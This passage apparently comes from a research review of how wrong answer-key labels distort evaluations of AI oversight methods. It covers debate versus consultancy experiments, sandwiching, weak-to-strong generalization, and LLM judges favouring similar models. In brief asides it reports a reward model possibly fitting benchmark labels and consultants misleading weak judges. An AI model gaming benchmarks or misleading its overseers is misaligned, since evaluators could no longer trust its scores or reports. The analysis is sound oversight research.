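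Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, excluding those classed as matters of taste. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or matters of taste, compared with 3% of the items that the test did not flag. A simple ranking by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label captured much of the signal, with a precision of 91.5% in its top 200.

However, most of the verdicts behind these figures came from GPT-5.4, which read arguments for and against each recorded answer, written by other strong models, and decided whether the label was wrong. If strong models make the same mistake, the test may flag a correct label as wrong, and GPT-5.4 may then agree. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but this does not rule out errors that it shares with the others. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand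 and found that GPT-5.4 identified many errors correctly but sometimes accepted the recorded answer when the question was a matter of taste.

GPQA shows how the test could flag a correct label. The test flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions that the audit could assess. Land and Bikel treated all GPQA labels as correct because they could not check them without specialist knowledge. On the flagged questions, weaker models appeared to guess, while stronger ones chose the same plausible option. If the labels are right, the stronger models chose a wrong option that the question writers had designed to mislead, and the pattern of answers is the same as for a label error.

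The audit also gives the most direct evidence that a particular model agrees with wrong labels. Five of the study's six reward models, which are trained to score responses by quality, behaved much like the other models on the flagged items. The sixth, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the recorded answer on 78% of the flagged items in the response-comparison benchmarks, against 38% for its peers. If 5% of the labels on a two-option test are wrong and two reward models have the same true accuracy, a model that matches the wrong labels 40 points more often than the other would score 2 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4 points higher.

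Skywork may have seen some of the labels, because its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets. They may also have tuned their data or chosen between versions to suit these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which happened, because the developers have not released the training data. The effect did not appear on the factual benchmarks.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

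Labels written by one model are more likely to favour another if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models shared mistakes on two public leaderboards. On one, which used MMLU's four-option questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on average 60% of the time when both were marked wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, models with the same architecture, and pairs of accurate models.

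They then used one model's answers as the answer key and rescored the other models. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those related to it, and lowered the scores of stronger models.

Both effects follow from the bias identity. Suppose the key is 90% correct, and the true accuracies of a weak and a strong model are 0.70 and 0.95. On the items where the key is wrong, the weak model is right 20% of the time and the strong one 70%. When either model is wrong on these items, it gives the same wrong answer as the key 60% of the time. The weak model then matches 48% of the wrong labels and scores 0.70 − 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.48) = 0.728. The strong model matches 18% and scores 0.95 − 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.18) = 0.898. The measured difference is 17 points, compared with a true difference of 25. Independent noise on four-option questions would have left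 a difference of nearly 22.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their metric, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is the agreement between unrelated models with the same accuracies. Unrelated models score 0 and identical ones can score up to 1. The full version uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, so it also counts how confident the models are. Across 130 models, CAPA rose with capability even between models from different developers.

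All nine judges studied by Goel and colleagues gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the accuracy of the marked model. Goel and colleagues did not establish that similarity causes the higher marks. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

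### Shared errors or wrong labels?

These studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with the recorded label. If the label is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the studies count them as making the same mistake.

Label errors alone can make accurate models appear to share many more of their mistakes. Suppose 6.5% of a set of four-option questions are mislabelled, the rate of faulty questions that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, and that two models make independent errors. If both have a true accuracy of 0.50, they will give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong. At 0.70 the figure is 45%, and at 0.90 it is 80%. The real effect on MMLU is probably smaller, because some of its faulty questions are unclear rather than mislabelled. Label errors also cannot explain why models from the same company agree more than others of similar accuracy.

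The same problem affects the evidence on current judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses from RewardBench 2. Each judge agreed with the recorded preference on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

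But three independent judges with a true accuracy of about 0.97 would produce the same correlation if 5% of the labels were wrong. Each judge would be marked wrong on about 8% of pairs, and any two would be marked wrong together on nearly 5%, mostly where the label was wrong and both judges were right. An error rate of 5% is quite possible, since Land and Bikel's test flagged about 10% of the RewardBench 2 items it could assess.

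Hossain and colleagues checked how sensitive their estimates were to label errors. Reversing a random 10% of the labels raised the average correlation only from 0.206 to 0.226. But they ran this check on ten much weaker judges, whose mistakes far outnumbered the reversed labels. Wrong labels can easily account for most of the recorded errors of a judge that is right 97% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic label errors could distort their estimates.

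Their results on a second dataset, on response safety, are harder to attribute to wrong labels. The same three judges agreed with the labels on only 71% of pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If the judges were independent, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce this. The judges may instead share a standard of safety that differs from the human raters'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) faced a similar difficulty in a grading study, where two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the labels. The data could not show whether the judges shared habits from training or the labels followed marking conventions that nobody had written down for the judges.

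Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often four models from different developers all gave the same answer and were all marked wrong. The rate was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, 3.0% on GPQA and 0.4% on MATH-500. On GSM8K it was 1.4%, more than three times the rate on MATH-500, although GSM8K's problems are much easier. Four strong models are unlikely to share that many mistakes in grade-school arithmetic, so wrong labels are the more likely explanation. On MMLU-Pro, real errors shared by the models probably account for more of the cases.

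Experts would have to settle the harder cases one by one. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a GPQA question with recorded answer B to which all four models answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the question may be flawed. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were marked wrong, and on the hardest, MedXpertQA, 79% were. When the models saw retrieved evidence against their answer, they abandoned 14% to 27% of the answers marked wrong and only 3% to 6% of those marked right. At least some of the unanimous answers marked wrong must therefore have been real shared errors.

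None of this shows how often a model shares the errors in a particular answer key. Two models can make the same mistakes on questions whose recorded answers are all correct, and their scores then contain no label bias. The bias depends on how each arm answers the mislabelled items, which researchers can measure only after someone has found and corrected them. If a model wrote or filtered the labels, evidence that models share errors is a good reason to expect related models to match some of the wrong ones. It is a much weaker reason if people wrote the labels, because a model would then have to repeat a person's mistake or have memorised the key.

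## How far can label noise change the results of sandwiching and debate experiments?

In most debate experiments, researchers use the answer key both to assign the debaters' sides and to score the judge. If the key is wrong on a question, the "honest" debater defends a false answer, and a judge who picks the correct answer is marked wrong.

### When the honest debater is on the wrong side

When a judge in a debate on the apple question chooses 240 over the recorded answer, 150, the experiment records a judge error and a loss for the honest side.

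Khan and colleagues measure judge accuracy in debates between two copies of one model. The judge is correct exactly when the honest debater wins, so judge accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate, and a wrong label changes both equally. They also convert win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. For two otherwise equal debaters, a win rate of *w* for the side with the correct answer corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀[*w*/(1 − *w*)] points. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent of who wins, the measured advantage of arguing for the correct answer shrinks as follows.

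| True win rate of the truth | Measured win rate | True advantage | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 147 | 131 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 382 | 315 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | unlimited | 512 |

Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive, which is encouraging for debate between stronger models. Independent label errors make that trend look flatter, because they lower measured accuracy most where the truth nearly always wins. The real trend may therefore be steeper than the reported one. Label errors could not have affected the ranking of debaters by persuasiveness, which depends only on how often a judge picks a debater's answer.

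Suppose a judge in consultancy picks the true answer 90% of the time when the consultant argues for it and 60% of the time when the consultant argues against it, for an average true accuracy of 75%. Suppose also that debate raises true accuracy to 85%. On mislabelled questions, measured accuracy is then 25% for consultancy and 15% for debate, so debate's ten-point lead becomes a ten-point deficit. If 5% of questions are mislabelled, the overall measured lead is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points, which is the true lead multiplied by the usual factor of 1 − 2*e*. Assigning sides from a wrong key therefore adds no further bias, provided that debate helps the judge as much on mislabelled questions as on the others.

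Debate may help judges more on mislabelled questions than on others. In experiments on QuALITY, the debaters can read the story and the judge cannot, and software confirms that the debaters' quotations are genuine. If the key is wrong, the "dishonest" debater has the better quotations. Raising debate's true accuracy on mislabelled questions from 85% to 95% would cut the measured lead from 9 points to 8.5, so the effect is small when few labels are wrong.

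When debaters choose their own side, neither is forced to defend a false answer, but judges are still scored against labels that may be wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that weak judges were much worse at catching a consultant's wrong choice than a debater's. On tasks with no hidden article, the stronger model chose the answer labelled correct 84% of the time, so 16 of every 100 choices were marked wrong. If 5 of every 100 questions had their two labels swapped, and the model chose the true answer on 90% of those, then 4.5 of the 16 choices marked wrong would actually be right. A judge who accepted them would be counted as fooled. The danger that a consultant misleads a weak judge is probably real, but label errors would exaggerate it.

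### Debates in which neither answer is right

Kenton and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into a debate by pairing the recorded answer with one of the other options, drawn at random. If the recorded answer to a four-option question is wrong, the draw picks the true answer only one time in three, and otherwise both debaters defend wrong answers.

Both answers in such a debate are false. If they are equally plausible, the judge is effectively guessing, and every arm scores half a point per question on average. Suppose a method's true gain is *g* on questions that offer a right answer. The expected measured gain is then (1 − *e*)*g* from the correctly labelled questions, minus (*e*/3)*g* from the reversed ones, and nothing from the rest. That comes to (1 − 4*e*/3)*g*, or 0.91*g* at an error rate of 6.5%. If every mislabelled question had included the true answer among its two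 options, the measured gain would be 0.87*g*.

Khan and colleagues used the best distractor as the second option, which is the wrong option that QuALITY's annotators found most tempting, rather than a random wrong option. When the answer key is wrong, the most tempting "wrong" option is quite likely to be the true answer, so most mislabelled questions in their experiment would have produced reversed debates.

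One wrong answer can be more plausible than another. If the apple question offers 150 and 120, the debater for 150 can rightly object that 120 leaves Nancy out. A judge who follows this argument is marked correct, and debate may bring out the objection more reliably than consultancy does. The measured gain would then rise even though nobody had come closer to finding the correct answer, 240. A judge who accepts or rejects a single proposed solution avoids this problem because they can always answer "incorrect".

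### Three experiments with the same reading test

The early results come largely from QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues tested people with and without a chat assistant on 100 questions from QuALITY and 100 from MMLU, allowing up to five minutes for each QuALITY question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, to argue and judge QuALITY questions in 413 sessions. They also tried GPT-4 as the debater and consultant. Khan and colleagues had models write all the arguments. Their main test sets had 400 questions for model judges and 153 for human judges.

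| Experiment | Judge | With the method | Consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | People | 75% (assistant) | – | 57% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | People | 77% (assistant) | – | 49% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
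| Khan and colleagues | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Bowman and colleagues did little filtering. In pilots, they found recurring formatting errors in MMLU, and they ran the experiment on a version in which the dataset's maintainers had fixed the most systematic ones. The two debate studies filtered more strictly, using only questions on which every annotator with unlimited time had given the recorded answer. Khan and colleagues also required those annotators to have rated the answer unambiguous.

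Keeping only questions on which all annotators match the label should remove nearly all label errors if annotators err independently. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and each annotator matches a wrong label 30% of the time and a right one 95% of the time. With three annotators, only about 0.2% of the remaining questions would be mislabelled.

The real rate seems to have been much higher. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate the recorded answer after each debate. The debaters called it entirely arguable 10% of the time and wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time. Counting each arguable answer as half wrong, Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, a label error rate of 7.5%. Annotators who misread a story probably tend to misread it in the same way, so they can all agree on a wrong label. The filter also kept questions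 that most hurried readers had got wrong, and a wrong or arguable label is one reason they might do so. However, debaters who had just spent an hour defending the other answer may have been biased against the recorded one.

Khan and colleagues' results point to a similar limit. A model judge that could read the whole story agreed with the answer key 92.5% of the time. Given the ceiling of 1 − *e*, at most about 7.5% of the labels can be wrong, unless that judge tended to match the wrong ones. Some of its disagreements were surely its own mistakes, so the true error rate is probably lower.

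A result from Michael and colleagues also suggests a lower rate of label errors. Their two best judges matched the answer key in all 36 of the human debates they judged. If 7.5% of the labels were wrong and these judges always chose the true answer, they would have had only a 6% chance of a perfect record. They may have been lucky, since they were the best two of a larger group. They may also have been good at guessing which answer the question writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues knew that some questions were faulty, and told judges to choose the answer the writer had marked as correct.

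This instruction changes what the experiment measures. Judges who suspect a mistake in the answer key now have a reason to vote for the answer they think is wrong, so measured accuracy partly reflects skill at predicting the key. The instruction also protects judges from a harsh penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label. Each debate was scored as log₂ of the probability the judge gave to the recorded answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gives the truth a probability of 95% loses 0.07 points if the label is right and 4.32 if it is wrong. If 3% of labels were wrong, that judge's average would drop by 0.13, more than a third of the 0.35 difference between human debate (−0.89) and human consultancy (−1.24).

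Michael and colleagues also sorted the judges' errors by cause. They blamed a bad question, one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong answer, for 13% of the errors in human debates (about 3 of 24) and 4% of those in human consultancies (about 1 of 25). If the judge deserved credit in all four cases, debate's accuracy would rise to 86.4% and consultancy's to 75.0%, widening the gap between them from 10.5 points to 11.4. We would expect the gap to widen if debate led judges to the truth on faulty questions, but the evidence is thin because nobody sorted the sessions that the answer key marked correct.

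### Code tests and grid puzzles

Elasky and colleagues chose their datasets with label quality in mind. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, which has improved tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solution must match a hidden grid exactly. A stronger model proposed each solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. Compared with open consultancy, debate changed the judge's macro-F1 as follows.

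| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions; the share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings. The Opus judge was a partial exception because it had at first rejected too many correct solutions, and the critic's opening mainly helped it accept them.

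Elasky and colleagues give no label error rate for either dataset, but an invented example shows how sensitive macro-F1 is to label errors. Suppose 740 of 1,000 programs are right, and the judge accepts 95% of these with or without debate. Debate cuts the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts from 50% to 25%, which raises macro-F1 by 11.1 points. If the tests pass a tenth of the wrong programs at random, the measured gain is 10.0 points. The tests mislabel only 2.6% of all programs, but the gain shrinks by a tenth because the errors all fall on wrong programs, which are the smaller class and the only one where debate changes the judge's acceptance rate. The measured gains on code are therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high, as long as the tests' mistakes are unrelated to what the critic finds.

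Their earlier experiments on another dataset, BigCodeBench, suggest that faulty labels can make debate look harmful. Judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests when they saw a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed program. An audit, in which language models did most of the initial review, then flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks (57%), mostly ambiguous instructions and faulty or weak tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test.

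Elasky and colleagues attribute this result to the critic's incentives. The debate rewards a critic for truthfully warning that a correct program will fail a faulty test. But a judge who heeded such warnings would reject more of the failing programs, not fewer. Several of the cases they describe fit a simpler explanation, that the programs were correct and the debate helped the judge see it. A perfect judge accepts every correct program, so its recorded false acceptance rate equals the share of test-failing programs that are correct.

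They also dropped mathematics problems scored by final answer, because the score did not always match the quality of the debate. In one trial debate, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the step on which the whole argument depended without properly checking it.

### Claims that the experimenters wrote

Carro and colleagues wrote their own 100 pairs of claims instead of using an existing answer key. They wrote ten pairs on each of ten topics, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and took the true claims from sources like NASA. In their main debate condition, 92 people each judged one pair before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that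 was not statistically significant.

Models can't have memorised the answer key for newly written claims, but the key could still be wrong, and no domain expert checked these claims. For example, the dataset treats as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A reader who takes "organ" to mean a working heart or kidney could reasonably disagree.

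Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with its side's general statement, to keep the two from drifting towards agreement. If the "honest" side's general statement on a topic were wrong, the "honest" debater would therefore have to defend it in all ten debates on that topic, which make up a tenth of the dataset.

In the human result, label errors alter the measured gain only if they affect judges who changed their minds. Debate moved 19 of the 92 judges from the recorded wrong claim to the recorded right one and 4 in the other direction. To reverse the gain, at least 8 of the 19 corrections would have to be on mislabelled pairs. However, a single error could remove its statistical significance. If just one of the 19 were mislabelled, the unadjusted *p*-value from an exact test would rise about fourfold, from 0.003 to 0.011. A similar increase would take the published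 value of 0.028, which allows for multiple comparisons, well above 0.05.

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the model judges, agreed with the answer key 96% of the time after reading the debates, so probably no more than about 4% of the labels are wrong. This limit would be too low if the model made the same mistakes as the authors, which is possible because it may have learned from the same sources.

### The gains recalculated

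The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in the papers. The first divides the measured gain by the factor for independent noise, and the second gives the measured gain plus or minus 2*e*, the largest possible bias. That limit holds even when the two arms answered different questions, as long as both sets of questions have the same label error rate, because wrong labels can shift each accuracy by at most *e*.

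| Comparison | Measured gain, points | Error rate used | Gain under independent noise | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, MMLU: assisted people over unaided people | 18 | 6.5% | 20 | 5 to 31 |
| Bowman, MMLU: assisted people over the model alone | 10 | 6.5% | 11 | −3 to 23 |
| Bowman, QuALITY: assisted people over unaided people | 28 | 6.5% | 31 | 15 to 41 |
| Bowman, QuALITY: assisted people over the model alone | 10 | 6.5% | 11 | −3 to 23 |
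| Michael, human debaters: debate over consultancy | 10 | 7.5% | 12 | −5 to 25 |
| Michael, GPT-4 debaters: debate over consultancy | −2 | 7.5% | −2 | −17 to 13 |
| Khan, model judges: debate over consultancy | 22 | 7.5% | 26 | 7 to 37 |
| Khan, human judges: debate over consultancy | 10 | 7.5% | 12 | −5 to 25 |
| Khan, either kind of judge: debate over unaided | 28 | 7.5% | 33 | 13 to 43 |
| Carro, human judges: after debate over before | 16 | 4% | 18 | 8 to 24 |
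| Carro, GPT-5.2: after debate over before | 6 | 4% | 6 | −2 to 14 |
| Carro, Claude Sonnet 4: after debate over before | −6 | 4% | −7 | −14 to 2 |

The error rates are the least reliable part of the table, because the MMLU figure includes unclear questions and the QuALITY figure is indirect. Bowman and colleagues also used different sets of 100 questions for assisted and unaided people. At an average error rate of 6.5%, two such sets could easily differ by three or four mislabelled questions, which could have favoured either group.

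Even so, assisted people clearly beat unaided people. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges clearly did better with debate than with no help, and debate also beat consultancy when the judge was a model. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate improved the human judges' accuracy. Label errors at these rates could not turn any of these gains into a loss, however the errors were distributed.

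Debate's advantage over consultancy with human judges is less secure. If the label noise is independent, the true gain is slightly larger than the measured one, but in the worst case label errors could account for the whole gain. Two separate studies found the same ten-point gain, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because both drew their questions from the hard part of QuALITY and may share many of the same wrong labels.

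For the true advantage to be zero, though, judges in debates would have to match the wrong labels 67 percentage points more often than judges in consultancies (0.10 / 0.15). That is hard to believe, because in every debate someone argues for the other answer with quotations from the story. The limited error analysis by Michael and colleagues also suggests the opposite. If only the 3% of answers that their debaters called wrong or probably wrong count as mislabelled, the worst-case range for the advantage in their study is 4 to 16 points. Whether debate keeps its advantage in the worst case therefore depends on how many of the arguable questions are counted as mislabelled.

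A similar concern applies to Bowman and colleagues' finding that people with a model beat the model alone, and to the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, where a few wrong labels on particular questions could account for the whole change.

### Could noise explain the null results?

Independent label noise is a poor explanation for why an experiment finds little or no gain. On two-option questions, 40% of the labels would have to be wrong to shrink a true gain of 10 points to 2.

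Label noise matters for the largest set of mixed results, from Kenton and colleagues (2024), who tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side. But on tasks with no article hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Among the judges, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse.

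Kenton and colleagues left out MMLU's business ethics questions because they lacked clearly right answers. One of their tasks, PrOntoQA, consists of logic puzzles that a program generates from formal rules, so its labels should be almost free of error. They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge was marked wrong, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The judge had made a logical mistake in 11 of the PrOntoQA debates. In 6 of the TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous, and the debater defending the answer recorded as wrong had found a reading that supported it. On such questions, debate may give judges more reasons to reject the recorded answer than they would find alone. This could hide a real gain on TruthfulQA, but it cannot explain the judge's failures on PrOntoQA.

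The two null results in Elasky and colleagues' experiment are even harder to blame on labels. The upper ends of their 95% intervals are 3.7 and 3.1 points. If label errors had shrunk the true gains by a fifth, correcting for that would still leave both limits below 5 points. The same programming problems also produced a gain of 14 points with a different pair of models, although each model wrote its own programs, so the tests' error rates may have differed. The transcripts, which show whether a judge checked the code without relying on the labels, suggest another cause. With a critic present, the gpt-oss judge checked the code for itself in only 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 67% to 82% without one.

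Label noise better explains one of the weak results with model judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 93% to 96%, which was not statistically significant. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would also score 96%, so debate may have corrected all of the model's real mistakes.

For the GPT-4 debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, sampling error matters more than label error. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +10 points. Even with a perfect answer key, the experiment could barely have ruled out the ten-point advantage that human debaters produced.

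## How does label noise change performance gap recovered?

Independent label errors make a gain look smaller than it is, but they leave performance gap recovered (PGR) unchanged. PGR divides one difference between accuracies by another, so if wrong labels shrink both by the same factor, the factor cancels.

### Equal noise cancels out

Suppose that label errors on a two-option test are unrelated to which items the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model get right. A model with true accuracy *a* then has an expected measured accuracy of (1 − 2*e*)*a* + *e*. Write *w*, *s* and *c* for the true accuracies of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. The added *e* disappears from each difference, which leaves

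measured PGR = (1 − 2*e*)(*s* − *w*) / [(1 − 2*e*)(*c* − *w*)] = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

With true accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and a label error rate of 0.10, the measured accuracies are 0.66, 0.74 and 0.82. These are too low by 4, 6 and 8 points, and the student's measured gain is 0.08 instead of 0.10. But the measured PGR is 0.08/0.16 = 0.5, the same as the true PGR.

The cancellation does not depend on the answer format. With free answers, independent errors multiply every accuracy by 1 − *e*. An answer checker that rejects the same share of every model's correct answers, and accepts no wrong ones, also multiplies every accuracy by a constant. For example, in a small image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor scored 56.6% on ImageNet, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.415. Guo found that 11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong.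 If those errors were independent of the models, the true accuracies would be about 63.7%, 72.2% and 84.3%, and the PGR would still be 0.415.

EleutherAI calculated PGR from a different score, ROC AUC, which is the probability that a model rates a random item labelled "yes" above a random item labelled "no". Suppose a share α of the "yes" items are really "no" and a share β of the "no" items are really "yes", regardless of how the model rates them. A random pair is then in the right order with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), reversed with probability αβ, and otherwise contains two items of the same true class, which the model orders correctly half the time. Adding these up gives

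measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

This is again the same straight line for all three models, so the PGR does not change.

Label noise does change other ratios. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also uses an "outperforming ratio", which divides the error of a strong model trained on a small labelled sample by the error of the weak-to-strong student. If the true errors are 0.20 and 0.10, the ratio is 2. With 10% of the labels wrong, the measured errors are 0.26 and 0.18, and the ratio falls to 1.44. The paper defines the ratio using excess error, the error above the unavoidable minimum. Subtracting the 0.10 error that even a perfect model would show from both measured errors restores the ratio to 2, but this requires knowing the label error rate. PGR doesn't need this adjustment because subtracting the weak supervisor's score removes the constant.

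### A smaller gap makes the ratio less stable

Independent noise still makes PGR harder to measure. To see by how much, calculate for each item

*x* = student's score − PGR × ceiling model's score − (1 − PGR) × weak supervisor's score,

where each score is 1 or 0. The average of *x* is zero, and when the gap is not too small, the standard error of PGR is roughly

(standard deviation of *x*) / (√*n* × measured gap).

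On a two-option item, a wrong label reverses all three scores. This changes the sign of *x* but not its size, so the standard deviation stays the same. The measured gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so the standard error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*). With a label error rate of 0.10, the standard error is 25% larger, and restoring the original precision takes 56% more items.

Suppose the true PGR is 0.5 and *x* is +½ or −½ on 36% of 1,000 items and zero on the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.3. If the true gap is 20 points, label noise at this rate raises the standard error of PGR from about 0.05 to 0.06, which hardly matters. If the gap is only 2 points, the standard error rises from about 0.47 to 0.59, and the experiment can't distinguish complete failure from complete success. With even smaller gaps, the formula breaks down because the measured gap may be zero or negative.

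Such gaps occur in practice. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six datasets of preferences between pairs of responses. On one dataset, a method beat the weak supervisor by about 1.2 points and had a PGR of 1,537.5%. On another, a method fell 3.42 points short of the weak supervisor and had a PGR of −1,315.4%. Dividing the changes in accuracy by these ratios gives gaps between the weak and ceiling models of about 0.08 and 0.26 points. On a test of 1,000 pairs, 0.08 points is less than one pair. Le and colleagues warn that the ratio can become extreme when the gap is small, and report the raw gain beside it.

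The second of those datasets is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the HH-RLHF test data, in which an automatic method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs and AI models from three companies reviewed them. One reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 191 labels wrong. At least two reviewers agreed that 118 were wrong, and all three agreed on 38. Even those 38 make up 0.44% of the pairs, more than the 0.26-point gap that Le and colleagues divided by. Errors this rare would hardly affect an ordinary gain, but if they favoured either model, they could change the sign of this PGR.

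The gap can also vanish because every model is nearly perfect. EleutherAI excluded four of its 25 datasets because all three models had an AUC above 0.999. These four datasets must have almost no random label errors, unless all the models could predict the errors too. If 1% of the "yes" labels and 1% of the "no" labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would have an AUC of only 0.99.

### When the models respond differently to wrong labels

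The cancellation fails if the models differ in how often they match the wrong labels. For two-option items, the bias identity gives

measured PGR = [true gain − 2*e* × (*R* of student − *R* of weak)] / [true gap − 2*e* × (*R* of ceiling − *R* of weak)],

where *R* is the share of mislabelled items that a model truly gets right. In the following cases, the true accuracies are always 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the true PGR is 0.5, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

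| Pattern of errors | *R* of weak, student, ceiling | Measured accuracies | Measured gap | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of all three models | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling model has learned the errors | 0.70, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Weak supervisor and student share the errors | 0.30, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.74, 0.84, 0.82 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
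| All three are equally affected | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the ceiling model's score is too high because it matches some wrong labels. The gap looks wider than it is, so the student seems to have recovered less of it than it has. This can happen when the test labels come from the same source as the labels that trained the ceiling model. For example, if the raters in both cases tended to prefer the longer of two responses, the ceiling model could learn to favor longer responses and score well by doing so.

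The third row shows the opposite. A weak supervisor may misread some questions the same way the answer key's writer did, and pass the misreading on to the student. The ceiling model, trained on mostly correct labels, may avoid the mistake, but the scoring then counts its correct answers as errors. In this row, the ceiling model is actually ten points better than the student but scores two points worse.

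Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, so this kind of inflation should weaken as the student grows. Burns and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term works mainly by making the student copy fewer mistakes. If the supervisor tended to match wrong test labels, a student that stopped copying it would lose credit on those items, and the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

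How much disagreement it takes to push PGR above 1 depends on how close the student already is. The student overtakes the ceiling model on a two-option test if

*R* of ceiling − *R* of student > (ceiling model's true lead over student) / 2*e*.

When 10% of the labels are wrong and the ceiling model is truly ten points more accurate than the student, label errors can push PGR above 1 only if the ceiling model's accuracy on the mislabelled items is more than 50 percentage points higher than the student's. If the ceiling model is truly only one point more accurate, a difference of just over 5 percentage points is enough. A PGR slightly above 1 is therefore much weaker evidence that the student has surpassed the ceiling model than it may appear.

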